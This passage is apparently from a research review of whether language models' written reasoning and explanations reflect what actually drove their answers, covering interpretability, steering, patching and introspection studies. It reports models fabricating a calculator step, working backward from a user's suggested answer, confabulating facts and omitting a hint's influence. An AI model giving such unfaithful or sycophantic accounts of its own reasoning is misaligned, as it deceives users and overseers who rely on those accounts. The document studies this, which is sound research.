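The most detailed evidence for the first link comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, produced individual answers. Individual neurons in the model's feed-forward networks are hard to interpret because one neuron often serves many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for those networks with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, calls the result a "replacement model."

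An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the next token. The researchers build it in four steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights and hidden states.
2. They swap in the features and keep the saved attention weights fixed. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original computation, they add the difference as an "error node," which nobody can interpret.
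3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to the input of every later one, which is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. They delete the parts that barely affect the output and group features with similar meanings by hand.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 points from features for Texas, 2 from features for capitals and 1 from error nodes. The graph then accounts for five sixths of that feature's input. In a real example, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

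The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues ran an interchange test on the same features in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento," as predicted.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues compared three chains of thought for short math problems. In the first, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained a path from 64 through features for square roots to 8, which matches the step Claude wrote.

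In the second, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and gave a number. The graph showed no calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting," the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talking without regard for the truth. They concede that their method may have missed a calculation. For example, the model could have favored certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

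The third problem used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. To get the final answer, Claude had to multiply the cosine by 5. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the multiplication by 5 activated features for dividing 4 by 5, and these promoted the digit 8. Claude had apparently worked backwards from the user's answer to a value for the cosine that would produce it.

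The answer 0.8 does not by itself show that Claude worked backward from the user's suggestion. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so actually calculating the cosine and rounding to one decimal place would also give 0.8. The interventions are needed to distinguish the two. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one, although the cosine had not changed. In the square-root problem, Claude found the right answer whatever the user suggested.

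These results are good evidence for claim 2, that something the explanation leaves out drove the answer. They also support part of claim 4, because the user's 4 was available to the process that wrote 0.8 and influenced it. They don't show that the model represented the suggestion as the reason for its answer. They also don't establish claim 5, that the model set out to mislead, since a model can fit a number to a target without representing the number as false.

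Claim 3, that the stated reasons did not drive the answer, is harder to judge. Barez and colleagues cite the example as a case where the conclusion does not depend on the reasoning. That seems right for the true value of the cosine, which apparently had no influence. But the written 0.8 may well have produced the final 4, since almost any model that reads "5 × 0.8 =" will continue with 4. One could change 0.8 to 0.6 in the text and see whether Claude then writes 3 or still writes 4. If it writes 3, the invented step helped cause the answer, even though it was made to fit that answer.

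### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. These examples show that Claude can work backwards, but not how often it does. The researchers also had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problem, so that example doesn't show that the method would uncover a rationalization nobody suspected.

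Because the attention weights are held fixed, a graph can show that information about the user's 4 reached the position where Claude wrote 0.8, but not why the model attended to the 4. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or to the use of hints were responsible, but their graphs contain no evidence either way.

Some of the agreement between graph and model is also automatic. The researchers hold the altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. After that layer, a chain of influence in the substitute may not exist in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in Claude's output. In the cosine problem, those changes agreed with the graph.

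Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces software that builds such graphs for open-weight models, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes building one for every step of a chain of thought. But someone still has to interpret the features, and most researchers who want to test hundreds of responses use simpler interventions.

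### Steering a decision before the reasoning begins

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether models decide to use a tool (a program they can call, for example to look up the weather) before they reason about it. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two benchmarks. The available tools could not fulfill some of these requests.

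A linear probe applied just before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions matched those of a probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. This supports claim 1 for the decision, or at least for something that predicts it. The prompt lists the tools, so it would be useful to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the prompt's text.

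Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models while they read the prompt and wrote their responses. The steering direction was the difference between the average hidden states before reasoning in cases with and without a tool call. Each figure below comes from 100 requests that they had not used to find the direction, at the highest strength they tried:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call dropped | Tool call added |
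|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Steering along a direction that separates true from false statements in an unrelated task never changed a decision, so the flips don't come from just any disturbance.

In one example, the user asked the model to play "Baby Shark," but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered toward using the tool, it noted the same mismatch, but then treated the volume function as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. In another example, the user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Qwen normally searched for one immediately. When steered away from using the tool, it questioned whether the city's name needed a state, wrote nearly three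 times as much, and asked for more details.

Two language models then compared each steered response with the normal one and assigned the change to one of six categories. These judges agreed on the category for 58 responses in which steering had made Qwen add a tool call on When2Call. They labeled 53 of these "confabulated support," meaning that Qwen had invented facts, parameter values or user wishes. In the other five, Qwen acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument. When steering made Qwen drop a tool call, the judges more often saw long hesitation or wavering.

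Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalizes the new decision. The examples fit this description, but the choice of requests explains part of the count. The researchers steered the model toward a tool call in cases where it had declined to make one, often with good reason. If a request lacks details that a tool needs, the model can call the tool only by inventing them, whatever caused the decision.

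### Whether steered reasoning resembles ordinary reasoning

Steered reasoning could differ from ordinary reasoning because the strongest edits may produce states that the model never reaches by itself. Adding the difference between the averages once is enough to move the average state without a tool call to the average state with one. At the highest strength, Esakkiraja and colleagues added 12 times that difference, or 30 times for GLM on BFCL. At a strength of 4, only 6% to 16% of Qwen's decisions flipped in thinking mode.

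It is also unclear when the steering had its effect. The researchers took the direction from states before the reasoning, but kept applying it until the end of the response. It may have changed an early decision that then shaped the text, or it may have biased every sentence and the tool call itself. On When2Call, the strongest steering flipped only 18% and 29% of Qwen's decisions without thinking, compared with 49% and 62% with thinking. If the reasoning merely defended a decision already made, it should not have made the model so much easier to steer. The written reasons may have helped to produce the new decision, in which case claim 3 would be false for these responses. But a longer response also gives the steering more positions at which to act, which could explain the difference.

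Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) encountered the same difficulty with different tasks in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible, to five models that had not been trained specifically to reason at length. Probes applied before the reasoning predicted the answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

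Cox and colleagues compared steering along the probe's direction with steering along random directions of the same length and at right angles to it. The probe's direction always flipped more answers, but the random ones often flipped many too, leveling off at around 50%. If steering made the model guess on yes-or-no questions, half its answers would also flip. At high steering strengths, responses increasingly contained no readable answer.

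Cox and colleagues had a language model sort the reasoning written before wrong steered answers. In "confabulation," the model states something false that supports its answer. For example, one steered response justified calling a sentence plausible by saying that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In "non-entailment," everything the model states is true, but the answer doesn't follow. Cox and colleagues argue that non-entailment shows that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. They concede that their steering also acted on the final answer, so the steering may have pushed the model toward one option at that point.

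In a rationalization, the reasons support the answer but did not produce it. Neither pattern by itself shows both. In non-entailment, the reasons don't support the answer, and in confabulation, they may have helped produce it. For example, steering could have made the model write that Messi plays basketball, and that sentence could then have led it to the answer. One could test this by stopping the steering before the answer and checking whether the false statement alone still leads to the wrong conclusion. Cox and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

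The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the reasoning. But replacing it with a misleading argument made every model change more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A model may thus have an answer before it writes its reasoning and still follow the reasoning when the two conflict.

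Even a perfect steering experiment would show only that a model can argue for a decision imposed on it, not that it usually reasons this way. The choice-blindness experiments have the same limit. They showed that people can explain a choice they never made, but not that people invent their explanations of real choices. To learn about ordinary reasoning, researchers could look for responses in which the model's early state already favors one decision, cancel only that preference before the reasoning starts, and check whether both the text and the decision change. It is also unclear how far Cox and colleagues' result extends, because steering changed few answers in either condition in a reasoning model they tested.

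### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

The second link is easier to test, because researchers can alter a written step and see whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) did this by altering hidden states. Its prompts contained made-up facts of the form "The r of X is Y." The model had to follow a chain of two to six of these facts and write down each intermediate result.

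Suppose the chain runs from Blin to Tarf to Mopo. In a second version of the prompt, a changed fact links Blin to Sorg instead of Tarf, and both versions link Sorg to Welk. The researchers save the hidden states where the model writes "Sorg" in the second version, insert those states where it writes "Tarf" in the first, and let it continue. The test succeeds only if the final answer becomes "Welk." This "flip-to-target" criterion is stricter than accepting any changed answer, because a patch that only confuses the model is unlikely to produce the predicted name.

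In Qwen3-4B, patching a written step at layer 8 produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same states were patched into a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt succeeded 83% of the time, so a written step had nearly as much influence as the corresponding fact. Patching positions after the answer never changed it. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because later positions had already gathered the information. So claim 3 is false for most steps in this task.

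Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the text itself, replacing the equivalent of "Tarf" with "Sorg." This produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, and they conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps. But text editing is a stronger intervention than patching. It replaces the name in every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the first seven layers, where later positions can still gather it. Some patches may therefore have failed because the original name was still available. A model that rereads an edited step and acts on it is also using what the text contains. The patching result is better read as a lower estimate of how much the answer depends on the steps than as a correction of the text-editing result.

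The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps, and 54.8% of patches succeeded at its best middle layer. Its success rate fell from 68.4% for chains of two facts to 29.7% for chains of six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. The smaller model solved only 120 of the 250 problems in the required format, so its figures describe only problems it solved.

### Difficulty and the use of written steps

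Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found the opposite trend on ordinary benchmarks, where a model can often solve a problem without written reasoning. They took correct solutions, inserted an error into one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B-IT followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without inserted errors fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

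Since the math problems had received numerical errors and the other benchmarks verbal ones, Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations:

| Inserted error | Grade-school math | Hard multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Wrong claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Across all their data, Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of error. This table supports the more modest conclusion that difficulty matters for both types, but the type of error also makes a difference of 46 percentage points on the hard arithmetic problems. A wrong number apparently does the most harm when the model needs it for the next calculation.

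Human readers found a trend in the same direction as the automatic labels, but of a different size. In a random sample, they attributed 24% of continuations to the inserted error on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on grade-school math. The automatic labels gave 44% for BIG-Bench Hard. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 rarely followed errors on any benchmark.

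When a model follows an error inserted into its reasoning, its answer depends on that text. When it doesn't follow the error, claim 3 remains open, because the model may have read the text and corrected it. A student who finds "7 × 8 = 54" in her own notes may recompute the product and continue correctly, even though she would have used the figure if it had still been 56. Jia and Mu could not reliably distinguish silent disregard from correction. Among responses that did not follow the error, the share labeled as silent disregard ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the judge.

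Jia and Mu state that they tested only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it reflects the computation that produced it. A step can affect the answer without reflecting that computation. The 0.8 in Claude's cosine problem may be an example, since the hint could have produced the 0.8, which could then have produced the answer. Evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning therefore counts against claim 3 but not against claim 2.

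### How an unmentioned suggestion shapes the text

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a hidden cause affects reasoning by keeping the response fixed and changing the prompt. They gave two models posts from people describing a moral conflict and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In one version, the user added, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

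With this suggestion, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses acknowledged the suggestion. Most of the other responses probably did not omit a real cause, because the suggestion seems to have changed only a minority of answers. But the drop in accuracy may understate the suggestion's effect, since the suggestion is correct for some posts.

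Im and colleagues ran the model over the same response twice, with and without the suggestion in the prompt, and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. Any difference must come from the suggestion, even if the response never mentions it. Comparing two different responses wouldn't show this as clearly, because they normally differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which differences come from the suggestion.

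They then looked for the places that carry this influence. A small network, trained to imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion, pointed mainly to the words of the question and to spaces, line breaks and punctuation. To test this in the original model, they copied hidden states at those positions from one run into the other and calculated:

recovery = 1 − (difference from the other run after the patch) / (difference before the patch)

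If the average difference falls from 0.50 to 0.42, the recovery is 16%. Patching the question and filler positions together recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching only the more effective of the two groups recovered about 11% in each model. Patching the same number of random positions recovered roughly an eighth to a half as much.

These positions therefore carry some of the suggestion's influence, but more than four fifths of the difference remained. Im and colleagues call the recovered part substantial. They patched only one layer, and the suggestion could still affect the other positions directly, so the remainder doesn't show that the suggestion acted in some other, more hidden way.

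The suggestion seems to be able to alter how a model describes the facts before it reaches a verdict, though the changes in wording are small. In one response, removing the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" after an apology and less likely to write "suspicious." In another, about a complaint over a delayed flight, the same change made Gemma more likely to write that the attendants had treated the author "unfairly."

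This establishes the first link, from an unmentioned cause to the text, and shows that the process writing the text had access to the suggestion. As in the cosine problem, that is only part of claim 4. The experiment supports claim 2 only for responses whose verdict the suggestion changed, and it doesn't test claim 5. For claim 3, the average over all positions is too coarse because it mixes the reasoning with the verdict. Making the same comparison only at the final letter would be more informative. If reasoning written with the suggestion leads to the same verdict after the suggestion is removed from the prompt, the reasoning can produce that verdict by itself. If the same reasoning leads to a different verdict, the suggestion affected the answer by a route that bypasses the reasoning.

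## Tests of explanations given after the answer

When a user asks a model why it chose B, the model has already answered, so its explanation can't have caused the answer. Researchers therefore can't test the explanation by changing it and checking whether the answer changes, as they do with a chain of thought. The model may still be reporting considerations that led it to B. To find out, researchers have to examine whether the process that writes the explanation draws on whatever caused the answer (claim 4).

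Suppose the professor's opinion made the model answer B, and the model then defends B without mentioning the professor. The same text could arise in two ways. The model may have generated arguments from the letter B alone, as an outsider would. Or the professor's opinion may have shaped the explanation too, for instance by making it sound more confident.

### A strong hint that explanations rarely mention

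Eftekharizadeh designed an experiment to tell these cases apart. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Without this hint, the models chose that option on about 22% of the 2,116 questions. The hint raised that rate by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B.

If the expert favored B, the next prompt contained the question, the hint and the answer B, followed by "Why did you choose (B)? Because". The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 16.7% when the model had not followed the hint and 3.1% when it had. This suggests that many of the mentions were disagreements with the expert.

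For every question, Eftekharizadeh wrote a second prompt in which the expert favored a different wrong option, such as C, but the answer to be explained was still B. Because the answer is the same in both prompts, any difference between the two explanations must come from the hint. Eftekharizadeh then ran three tests to find out how the hint reached the explanation.

### Components that matter for the explanation

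Component attribution ranks parts of the model, such as attention heads, by how much each contributes to an output. In early trials with a different kind of hint, 24 of the 476 components in Qwen3-1.7B accounted for 91% of the hint's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same types in the same layers did. The ratio for the hint's effect on the explanation was 2.42, which looks like evidence that a few components account for much of that effect too.

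But some components matter for any fluent text, so altering them changes the explanation whether or not they carry the hint. Eftekharizadeh therefore required the result to hold on separate questions. The top components had to contribute at least twice as much as random ones, and the effect had to be at least twice its own spread. Both ratios fell short, at 1.85 and 0.57. The second is the more serious problem, because a measurement this noisy can't distinguish a widely distributed effect from no effect. The random components matched the top ones only in layer and type. A more direct control would match them on their importance for text in general, as Eftekharizadeh's own standard requires.

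Changing the hint from B to C had little effect to trace. It shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first word by only 0.074, measured by the same sum of p × log(p / q) that Hong and Quan used for black images. The hint slightly affects the explanation, but changing any letter in a prompt might have as much effect.

### Moving states from the answer to the explanation

Eftekharizadeh next patched the states of selected components from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. The result is a fraction of what the hint itself does:

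movement = (shift toward the C prompt's probabilities after the edit) / (shift when the hint itself changes from B to C)

A movement of 1 means that the edit had the same effect as changing the hint. On 40 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, states from a run with the original hint produced a movement of 0.194. That looks as if a fifth of the hint's effect had passed from the answer to the explanation. But states from a run with the other hint produced 0.189. The control separates what the two donors have in common from what depends on the hint:

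general effect = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.1915

hint-specific effect = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

The large general effect came from misaligned tokens. The first version of the test deleted the hint sentence from a comparison prompt, which shifted the later tokens, so the patch placed states from the hint onto unrelated words. Eftekharizadeh then replaced the sentence with a neutral one of the same length, and the difference between the donors became −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. The main text describes the remaining general effect as clearly nonzero, but the appendix gives it as −0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.035. Both intervals include zero, so the corrected test detected no transfer of either kind.

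Another control used donors whose hint pointed to an option that did not exist. These donors had a general effect of −0.053, with an interval that excluded zero, and almost no hint-specific effect.

### A direction that encodes the hint

The most targeted test was an edit to the part of the hidden state that encodes the hinted option. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the state in the run with one hint from the state in the run with the other, which cancels whatever the question contributes to both. The next step was to estimate one vector per option letter, so that the vector for C minus the vector for B predicts the difference between those two runs. R² measures how well this works on questions not used for the estimate:

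R² = 1 − (squared size of the prediction errors) / (squared size of the differences)

The vectors predicted the differences very well, but that supports only claim 1. The test also used layer 2 or 3, where states still closely reflect the prompt. Eftekharizadeh later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. The hint changed its answers less than half as often as those of its larger relative, but the two models' R² values were almost the same.

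To test whether the explanation uses this information, Eftekharizadeh edited the state at the last token before the answer and measured how much the state at the last token before the explanation moved. One edit erased the state's component along the line from the vector for B to the vector for C. The other replaced that component with its value from the run with the other hint.

| Model | Hint's effect on the answer | R² | Movement after erasing | Movement after replacing |
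|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 0.938 | 0.00% | −0.02% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.955 | 0.28% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 0.972 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 0.941 | −0.06% | 0.05% |

Only three of these movements are statistically distinguishable from zero: 0.28% in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.01% in Qwen3-8B and 0.05% in Llama-3.2-1B. Even the largest is less than 1/300 of the effect of changing the hint.

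### Scrambled labels and random directions

A direction that predicts the hint may affect the explanation for reasons unrelated to the hint. To check this, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels, re-estimated the vectors by the same procedure and repeated the edits.

Suppose only two entries of the hidden state vary. On four questions, changing the hint from B to C changes these entries by (3, 9), (3, 7), (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. To scramble the labels, we pretend that the hint changed from C to B on the last two questions. This flips the signs of their changes, giving (−3, −1) and (−3, 1), so the average is now (0, 4) and the scrambled direction is (0, 1).

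Suppose the state is (2, 1). The first entry tracks the hint most reliably, but the explanation depends only on the second, which affects wording in general. Erasing the hint direction changes the state to (0.8, −0.6), so the second entry falls by 1.6. Erasing the scrambled direction changes it to (2, 0), so the second entry falls by 1, or 63% as much.

Comparison with a random direction would probably not have revealed this. In a state with 2,500 entries, a random direction of length 1 typically has a value of about 0.02 in each, so erasing it would barely change the second entry. Erasing the hint direction would have a much larger effect, and a researcher might conclude that the hint's content made the difference.

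The result was similar in Llama-3.2-3B. Eftekharizadeh erased random directions that matched the way the model's states normally vary, which moved the explanation by −0.07% on average. Erasing the hint direction moved it by 0.28%, and the difference was clear in all three repetitions. But erasing the scrambled directions moved it by 0.17% to 0.22%, or 61% to 76% of the hint direction's effect. This did not meet the rule set in advance, which required a share below 50% even at the upper end of its confidence interval.

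However, the scrambled-label control may be too strict. In the example, the second entry rises by 4 on average when the hint changes from B to C. If that isn't a coincidence, erasing that difference removes some real information about the hint. *SteerCheck* (2026) raises this problem for a related control that randomly reverses the signs of such differences, because the resulting direction can remain aligned with the original.

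The problem could be considerable in Llama-3.2-3B, where the option vectors accounted for about 95% of the differences between runs. A random mixture of those differences should still consist mostly of option vectors, but in the wrong proportions. The failed control therefore shows that much of the effect doesn't depend on matching the right pair of options. The effect may still depend partly on the hint, since the hint direction had a significantly larger effect than the scrambled one in two of the three repetitions.

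### The size of an edit

The example also shows why Eftekharizadeh measured the size of every edit. Both directions have length 1, but erasing the hint direction moves the state by 2, while erasing the scrambled direction moves it by 1. Relative to its size, the scrambled edit has the larger effect on the second entry.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the hint edits, so comparing the two was fair. The edits along random directions were about 1.9 times as large as the hint edits.

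Llama-3.2-1B was the only model to pass, and only when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component instead of erasing it. The hint direction then had a clearly larger effect than both controls in all three repetitions. But its edits were roughly three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's. This imbalance is hard to avoid because replacing a component changes the state by exactly as much as the two runs differ along the chosen direction, and the hint direction follows the difference between the runs.

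Edit size may not explain the whole result. The scrambled edits were 36% to 39% as large as the hint edits but produced only 16% to 23% of the effect. If effects grew in proportion to size, those percentages would be about the same. This comparison is rough because effects need not be proportional, and a new experiment with equal-sized edits would be more convincing. The movement was also only 0.05% of what changing the hint produces, and erasing the same direction had no clear effect.

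The comparison is also ambiguous because changing the expert's choice from B to C while the answer stays B makes the expert disagree with the answer. The edit may therefore have changed the model's representation of whether the expert agrees, rather than which option the expert favors. Comparing hints toward C and D while the answer stays B could separate these, since the expert disagrees in both cases.

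### Routes the tests could have missed

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the tests did not establish access to the hint, but does not claim that the models lacked access. This caution is justified because the edits were unlikely to block the hint's influence. They changed one direction at one position and left the hint sentence in the prompt, so the model could still get the hint from that sentence or from other positions that had copied it. Blocking attention from the explanation to the hint sentence would at least test whether the explanation draws on that sentence directly.

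Some of the explanations were also for an answer that the model had not chosen. Llama-3.2-1B did not choose the hinted option on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions, but it was still asked to explain why it had. These cases resemble the choice-blindness experiments and provide little evidence about how a model explains its own choices.

The explanations were limited to 48 tokens. A search for overlooked mentions of the expert found eight, seven of which the limit had cut off just before the relevant word, so longer explanations might mention the hint more often. The edits almost never changed the written text, so even the positive results concern small changes in probability rather than different reasons. The largest model had 8 billion parameters. The hint was a sentence in the prompt, and a bias acquired in training may work differently.

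### Comparing the causes of an answer and its explanation

One can also look for shared causes without planting a hint. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, replaced a few decisive words in a question so that a different answer became correct. They then patched states from the original run into the altered one, at one layer and position at a time. For each patch, they recorded how much it restored the probability of the original answer and, separately, of the original explanation. This gave them two maps of causal effects, which they compared using cosine similarity:

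score = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of the answer's map × length of the explanation's map)

Suppose patches at three places have effects of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 on the answer. If their effects on the explanation are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the score is 1, because the effects are half as large but in the same proportions. If their effects on the explanation are instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.25.

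Yeo and colleagues tested six Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on three datasets. The scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.51. Versions trained to follow instructions always scored higher than the corresponding base models, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that this training tends to make explanations more faithful. However, the prompts for the base models included three worked examples, while those for the instruction-trained versions included none, which may account for part of the difference.

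A high score shows that the same places matter for the answer and the explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation states the real reasons for the answer. If the professor's sentence strongly influenced both, the score could be high even though the explanation never mentioned the professor, so the score might detect a cause that the model uses without naming it.

The score could also be high because any text about a question depends on the question's decisive words. One could test this by having the model summarize the question and comparing the summary's map with the answer's. If the summary scored as high as the explanation, the score would be weak evidence about explanations in particular.

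Other measures can give very different results. For the smallest base model on a commonsense task, Yeo and colleagues report a score of −0.06, while CC-SHAP gave 0.82. CC-SHAP also compares the causes of the answer and the explanation, but it estimates the importance of input words instead of hidden states. Yeo and colleagues argue that CC-SHAP depends on unnatural combinations of words, which may be a good reason to prefer patching but doesn't validate their own score.

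*Introspective Coupling* (2026) applies a similar idea to models trained to explain their own behavior. It patches states in the part of the prompt that is the same for questions about the answer and questions about the explanation. If the answer and the explanation depend on the same states, patches with a large effect on the answer should also have a large effect on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.527 even in a baseline model whose explanations did not track its own behavior especially well. Some of that correlation could come from patched locations that matter for almost any output, so this test also needs a control for general importance.

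### Correct reports without introspection

An explanation that names the hint doesn't prove that the model had access to how the hint affected its answer, either. The professor's opinion is in the prompt, so anyone who reads the prompt can guess that the opinion influenced the answer. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same problem for people's explanations.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal, and the model must represent something about its own states rather than merely react to them. A model uses its hidden states to judge whether a review is positive, for example, but that judgment would not count as introspection.

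Singh and colleagues first reexamined experiments in which models had learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. In one experiment, the labels described how strongly a model represented its own knowledge or a conflicting claim in the prompt. Llama-3-70B predicted the two sets of labels with 46% and 54% accuracy. They then trained a classifier on only the initial word vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it reached 50% and 55%. The model's success therefore did not require access to its hidden states.

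Their other target was an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Some Claude models sometimes did, and Lindsey concluded that they have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness.

Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward the concept, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with such a prompt. With one wording that let it choose between the two explanations, Llama-3.1-70B attributed 40.2% of real injections to an injection and 37.6% to the prompt. These reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual.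 Singh and colleagues could test only open-weight models, so the Claude models that Lindsey studied might do better.

As a control for after-the-fact explanations, researchers could give a second model the question, the hint and the answer, and ask it why the first model chose B. If the second model names the professor just as often, the first model's explanation doesn't show that it had special access to the cause of its answer.

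*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out further requirements. A report must be accurate, change when the internal state it describes changes, and come from a representation of that state rather than a direct translation of the state into words. Eftekharizadeh's edits help test whether an explanation depends on the state, but even a clear success would not show whether the model represented the hint as the reason for its answer.

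Singh and colleagues regard a 2025 experiment by Plunkett and colleagues as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between condos. Each person was assigned random weights for five attributes, and the training examples contained the choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the models then reported how much each attribute mattered. Their reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without this training.

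These reports contained information about the causes of the models' choices that nobody could have inferred from the prompt. But the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and retrieved them when asked, without monitoring any decision. The experiment also concerned lasting preferences. A model could report those accurately and still be unable to tell that a professor's opinion had decided one particular answer.

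## Evidence that a model knew its statement was false

A rationalization can be sincere. To call one a lie, researchers also need evidence for claim 5, that the model represented its statement as false and made it to mislead. They can look for the representation with probes, as they did for the color blue. But the representation must also have helped to produce the statement. A model that would have written the same sentence whether it represented that sentence as true or false was indifferent to the truth, which is closer to what Frankfurt called bullshitting.

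It also matters which statement is the alleged lie. Suppose a user asks a model whether Venus or Mercury is larger. Without a hint, the model answers "Venus." When told that a professor favors Mercury, it writes that Mercury is larger and gives an argument that doesn't mention the professor. It has made a claim about the planets and an implicit claim about why it gave its answer. It could represent the first claim as false without representing anything about the second. Most lie detectors test claims of the first kind, but whether the explanation is dishonest depends on the second.

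### When a hidden state counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Applied to the sentence "Mercury is larger than Venus," they require the following:

- **Accuracy:** The method that decodes this sentence as false is usually right about other facts that the model should know.
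- **Coherence:** It decodes "Mercury is not larger than Venus" as true and "Venus is smaller than Mercury" as false. It also works for combinations, such as "Mercury is larger than Venus and Paris is in France."
- **Uniformity:** The same method works for history or medicine as well as for planets.
- **Use:** The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it determines what to write.

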